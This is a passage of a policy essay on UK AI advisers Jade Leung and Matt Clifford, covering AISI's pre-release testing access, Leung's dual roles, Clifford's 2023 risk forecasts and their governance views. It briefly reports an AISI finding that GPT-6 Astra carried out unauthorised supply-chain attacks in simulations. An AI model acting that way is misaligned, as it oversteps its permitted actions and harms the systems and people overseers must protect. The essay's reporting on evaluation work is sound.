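Leung's last months in the post showed how fragile AISI's access to unreleased models was. On 8 July Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI was getting recent frontier models before release and that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In an August interview quoted in IT Pro's *Reports* (2026), he called this access "really, really unique", said only the United States shared it, and said he would look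 at regulation if it became necessary. By 25 September, there were reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let AISI test its new models, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

AISI still had some access, since on 28 September it published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But a test is more useful before release, when the developer can still fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting top technical staff. They also describe its way of working as under threat. I think they are right to separate AISI's effectiveness from the security of its position. Leung and her colleagues built a team that could test the best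 models in the world, but only Parliament could give that team a legal right to access them.

### Her year as the Prime Minister's adviser

Leung's work in Downing Street is much harder to trace than her work at AISI. The notice of her appointment described a broad remit, and the Cabinet Office's statement a year later said, in almost equally general terms, that she had "helped shape the government's approach to advanced AI" across public services, national security and economic growth. Narayan was more specific, crediting her with winning an AI agreement with Ukraine and "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", as well as with her work on AISI.

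Burnham and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, signed the Ukraine deal, which is mainly about defence, in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. According to the UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, Britain becomes the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform holding data from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors on the battlefield. Developers can use the data to train AI to recognise tanks, drones and other objects. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and companies.

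Three British start-ups are involved in pilot projects. One project uses buried fibre-optic cables as a sensor to detect intruders, and was about to start at a British defence site. Another is exploring low-power AI chips for drones and robots.

The text the two leaders signed, the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), is more modest. It commits them to cooperate through government, industry and universities, starting with pilots, and leaves further arrangements for the following months. It does not mention Avengers AI Labs and is not legally binding.

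Neither document names Leung. The announcement quotes Burnham, Narayan and Defence Secretary Wes Streeting, and the declaration puts "senior Defence leads" in charge of delivery. Her absence is weak evidence against Narayan's account, since governments seldom name the advisers who negotiate an agreement. As minister for AI, Narayan was in a position to know, but his tribute is the only basis for crediting her with the deal, and he does not explain in it what she did.

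His claim about Growth Zones needs more qualification. Clifford had proposed the zones, and Starmer's government had chosen the first site seven months before Leung became adviser. She could have helped to set up later ones, but "establishing" overstates her role if it means that the policy was hers.

Her work with other governments is slightly more visible. In 2025 she travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. The visit may have helped, but several countries had already set up similar bodies. Olivia Shen, a University of Sydney researcher who helped organise the visit, called AISI a template for other countries.

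### Holding both jobs, and a past at OpenAI

For 13 months Leung both helped to run AISI and advised the Prime Minister, who had to decide what to do about its findings. The advantage was that someone who knew the latest test results, and how far to trust them, could explain them to the Prime Minister without waiting for a paper to pass through a department.

Leung's two roles could conflict, because an adviser may have to judge AISI's work from outside. A Prime Minister might want to know whether AISI needs more money, whether its tests are any good, or whether it is too close to the companies whose cooperation it depends on. Leung had an interest in each answer. When AISI published its Trends Report, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) quoted her under both her job titles. She called the report the "most robust public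 evidence" from any government body on how fast AI was advancing. She may well have been right, but she was endorsing her own organisation's report while serving as the Prime Minister's adviser.

There was also a possible conflict in the other direction, because her Downing Street role included promoting economic growth, and a government that wants investment from AI companies has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. AISI's published results do not suggest that this made the institute reluctant to embarrass them.

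The same results are the best evidence on whether Leung's time at OpenAI led AISI to protect the company, whose models it tests. Three days after Kelly's article, and before Leung left, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. An institute protecting OpenAI probably would not have published that. But AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can check only part of its record.

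Hogarth sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining, a decision he called "expensive". The notice of Leung's appointment did not cover her finances, so it doesn't show whether she had any investments to sell.

No criticism of her double role or her OpenAI background turned up in the coverage of her appointment. UKTN and Markson reported both without objection. Clifford treated her time at leading AI companies as a qualification and called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser", meaning himself. Nobody in that coverage defended combining the jobs in any detail either. AISI simply stated on its website that its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser.

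### The change of role in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of "personal circumstances". She became Vice-Chair of AISI, Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, and a part-time Distinguished Visiting Fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

She already knew the Taskforce's director general, Ollie Ilott, who had been AISI's director when she was its chief technology officer. In November 2024 they reviewed the institute's first twelve months in *Our First Year*.

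## What have Clifford and Leung said about the risks of AI?

Clifford made his best-known remarks about AI risk in June 2023, two months before his first formal appointment on AI. He was then chairing ARIA and helping Sunak set up the 2023 taskforce. TalkTV, a British television channel, asked him about a statement that some 350 AI experts had signed the week before. The signatories, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

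### The TalkTV interview

Clifford called the near-term risks of AI "pretty scary", according to *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, a PA news agency report in The Irish Times. He said people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or to launch large cyberattacks. The long-term risk, which he took to be the signatories' main concern, was that people might "effectively create a new species" more intelligent than themselves. He conceded that a forecast of two years for this was at the "bullish end of the spectrum", or among the fastest.

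Clifford made headlines by saying that, given where he expected AI models to be in two years' time, biological or cyber threats "could kill many humans – not all humans". He was forecasting what AI would make possible, not predicting that the deaths would happen.

Reports conflict on what Clifford said about the chance of extinction. When the interviewer asked for a percentage, he replied "I think it is not zero", according to The Irish Times. But Verdict, a technology news site, wrote that he put the chance at "zero". The Irish Times version is more likely to be right, because it gives his whole answer while Verdict quotes one word, and a reporter is more likely to leave out a "not" by mistake than to add one. "Not zero" could mean one in a million or one in two, so the interview doesn't show how worried he was about extinction.

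Clifford soon complained that headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. In a Twitter post quoted by Verdict, he wrote that the risks were real and deserved urgent work, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". He had a good case against Verdict, which told readers that society might have two years to save the world, but the Irish Times' headline, about technology that could help produce killer weapons, was close to what he had said.

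He also told TalkTV that national rules would not be enough and that AI needed global regulation. The National reports that he wanted countries such as Russia and China to hear this message too, and that he compared the mood to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people found it easy to dismiss warnings about something unfamiliar. When reporters asked Sunak's spokesman about these personal opinions the next day, he said the government was "not complacent" about the risks but that AI also offered significant opportunities. He would not say whether Sunak planned to raise the idea of an international regulator with President Biden that week.

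### Did the two-year forecast come true?

The two years Clifford spoke of ended in June 2025. He was talking about capability, so whether he was right depends on whether the models of that time could have given serious help to someone planning a mass killing.

The evidence on biology is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, using models from almost exactly the date Clifford had named. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. AISI's results from the same year were more worrying, since novices with a frontier model were much better at writing a feasible plan for work with viruses. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can write most of a plan, but a person has to carry it out by hand. The trial could also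 have missed a modest effect because it was small, but it is the better test of Clifford's forecast, because it measured what people could do in a laboratory.

Anthropic was already treating the danger as a serious possibility. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It treated a later model as having reached its risk threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). These decisions were about when to take precautions, and they don't show that anyone could have built a weapon.

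Clifford's date looks too early for cyberattacks. No model finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network until April 2026, and breaking into a company's network falls far short of killing people. On biology, a leading developer could no longer rule out serious help from AI by about his date, but a trial with novices still could not detect it.

Clifford also told TalkTV that "right now we don't" know how to control these models, a claim that has held up better. In November 2026, AISI's directors told Burnham that they had no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

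### What Clifford told MPs in November 2023

Clifford was noticeably calmer five months after the interview, when he appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as Sunak's representative. He told the MPs that "our view" was that the risk of misuse from existing models was "relatively low". He called it an open question whether someone could use a model to carry out a large cyberattack or to plan a biological attack from start to finish. On television he had said that people could already use AI for such attacks. A recipe is only one step in a biological attack, so his two statements about biology are compatible, but his statements about cyberattacks are harder to reconcile.

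Clifford argued for acting anyway because it was uncertain what future models would be able to do. OpenAI had finished building GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million, and he expected developers to invest between 10 and 100 times as much in the models of 2024. More investment generally produced more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could say in advance what a particular model would be able to do, and by default a very wide range of people would then have access to it. He could not think of a comparable moment in his 12 years of investing in new technology.

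Clifford used "safety" to cover two problems. One was finding out what powerful systems could do and limiting who could use their most dangerous abilities. The other was making sure that a system did what its user intended. He rejected the usual division between short-term and long-term risks, arguing that models would be very powerful by 2024, which was not far away.

Clifford was more guarded about open-source models, which developers publish in full for anyone to use and modify. Supporters value the transparency and don't want a few American companies to control the technology. Opponents worry that a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it. Clifford set out both cases without choosing between them, and predicted that this would be one of the hardest questions for policymakers.

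Clifford presented some of his answers as personal views. When Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, asked whether AI might become sentient, Clifford said that nobody knew how to make a machine conscious, and that this mattered little for safety. A biased hiring system, for example, can unfairly deny someone a job whether or not it is conscious. Clifford did not expect AI to match people across all domains in 2024 or 2025, and it did not. But he said that some very intelligent people in the field thought it "totally possible" within the decade, and that governments should prepare for the shock.

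Clifford also explained why an investor would emphasise safety. He argued that people will only adopt AI that is safe, so testing the big developers' models would help the small firms that build products on them. He denied that this was regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules for their own benefit, because the large companies were the ones facing the tests. That only partly answers the charge, because a rule that costs every developer the same is easiest for the richest to afford and may protect them from new competitors.

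### From the Action Plan to Anthropic

In the Action Plan of January 2025, Clifford worried most about a different danger, that Britain would have no stake in a technology that other countries controlled. The plan also backed AISI. His reasoning was similar to his reasoning in 2023, when he wanted governments to start testing models before they knew how dangerous the next generation would be. He now wanted them to invest before they knew how valuable it would be. Ministers had asked him for a plan about opportunities, so its emphasis is weak evidence that he had become less worried about the risks.

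In a post quoted by The Stack, Clifford gave his reason for joining Anthropic in September 2026: decisions about AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor". The company told The Stack that he would join a policy and global affairs team of 70 and help it maintain "productive relationships with governments in every region".

openDemocracy thought his words about people wanting agency over AI rang hollow, because Britain gains agency by growing its own AI companies. It also compared him to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the American government who joined OpenAI and was surprised when people attributed his online comments to the company. In openDemocracy's view, people who take such jobs can no longer expect others to treat them as independent. This doesn't make Clifford insincere. But his job is now to represent Anthropic to governments, and outsiders can't easily separate his own opinion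 of AI risk from his employer's.

### Leung's research before government

Leung's 2019 thesis was about who would govern AI, and she returned to the subject in two papers she co-wrote in 2023, while she worked at OpenAI. Both papers are featured on her GovAI profile.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Jade Leung co-wrote, describes three problems that make the most capable models hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers struggle to stop people misusing a model that is already in use. The abilities can also spread quickly through open publication, theft or imitation. The paper argues that self-regulation by companies is a useful start but will not be enough. It calls on governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and have some way of enforcing the standards, which might include licences.

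Licensing was already under discussion in Britain. In the week of Clifford's TalkTV interview, Lucy Powell, then Labour's digital spokeswoman, proposed that companies should need a licence to build advanced models, as they do for medicines and nuclear power, according to The Irish Times. Labour won the next election, but by November 2026 its governments had not introduced such a licence.

The other paper, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, distinguished between testing whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and testing whether it is inclined to use that ability to cause harm. A model might pass one test and fail the other. The paper said developers should use the results when deciding whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how well to protect it from theft. Under Leung, AISI later tested models for both dangerous abilities and the inclination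 to use them harmfully.

Each paper had more than 20 authors from companies, universities and research groups, and people who sign a joint paper often disagree about parts of it. Leung was willing to put her name to the papers' proposals in 2023, but that doesn't show how strongly she supported any one of them, such as licences, or whether she still does.

### What Leung has said in government

Perrigo interviewed Leung for TIME in 2024, when she was AISI's chief technology officer. She had taken a large pay cut to leave OpenAI, and said the move was worth it for the chance to influence how people govern AI. She told him that decisions about the most powerful systems should belong to "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", and "by definition" had to be made outside the companies that build them.

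This goes further than AISI's powers, since the developer still decides whether to release a model. Leung was also describing the kind of organisation she was helping to build, which she called the best single place to have a model evaluated across a range of frontier risks. At the time, AISI had completed two tests of unreleased models, including one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

As the Prime Minister's adviser, Leung spoke more like a scientist presenting results. When AISI published its first Trends Report in December 2025, she said its job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science", according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). She was speaking for AISI and made no forecast of her own in the statement.

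In a New York Times interview in May 2026, reprinted by The Star, Leung said that what "keeps me up at night" was how fast AI was moving compared with the governments and other institutions that have to respond to it.

AISI's measurements and the government's record both support her. Testing was still voluntary 22 months after ministers promised to consult on a law. If the length of cyber task AI could complete alone doubled every eight months, the slower of the two rates in the AISI directors' letter, it would have grown nearly sevenfold in that time. If it doubled every five months, it would have grown about 21-fold. These figures cover only one kind of task, and a model that can work alone for longer isn't proportionally more dangerous. But if a government takes two years to consult, the models it makes rules for will be very different from those that existed when it began.

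### How their views compare

Clifford and Leung have both taken seriously the possibility that AI could help people carry out cyber or biological attacks, and that people could lose control of it. Clifford has discussed a wider range of risks. He counted bias as a safety problem in 2023, and in 2025 he added the danger that Britain would depend on technology it had no share in. Leung's main worry in 2026 was that governments might understand a risk and still respond too slowly.

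Clifford has been more willing than Leung to give dates. His forecast that AI could enable mass killing within two years is specific enough to check, and it was probably somewhat early. Leung's warning about the pace of change has no deadline, so no single result could prove it wrong, but it is less useful to a minister deciding when to act.

They differ most clearly on who should make the important decisions. Both think companies should not make them alone. Leung wanted to give them to a public body. In his statement on joining Anthropic, Clifford ruled out leaving them to any one actor, which could include a government as well as a company. Each position suited the adviser's employer at the time, since Leung worked for a public body that tests AI and Clifford had joined a company that wants a say in the rules. But Clifford was already defending a shared arrangement in 2023, when he worked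 for Sunak and the companies had agreed to let governments test their models.

Clifford called for global regulation in June 2023, but by November he was defending the voluntary agreement that Sunak's government had been able to get. He has consistently wanted close scrutiny of the few companies at the frontier and light regulation for everyone else. The most demanding proposals Leung has put her name to, for compulsory reporting and possibly licences, date from before she joined the government. In later interviews she has argued for public testing but has not asked for a law to require it. She may have changed her mind, but British officials rarely campaign in public for laws their ministers have not proposed, so her silence is weak evidence of what she told Starmer and Burnham in private.
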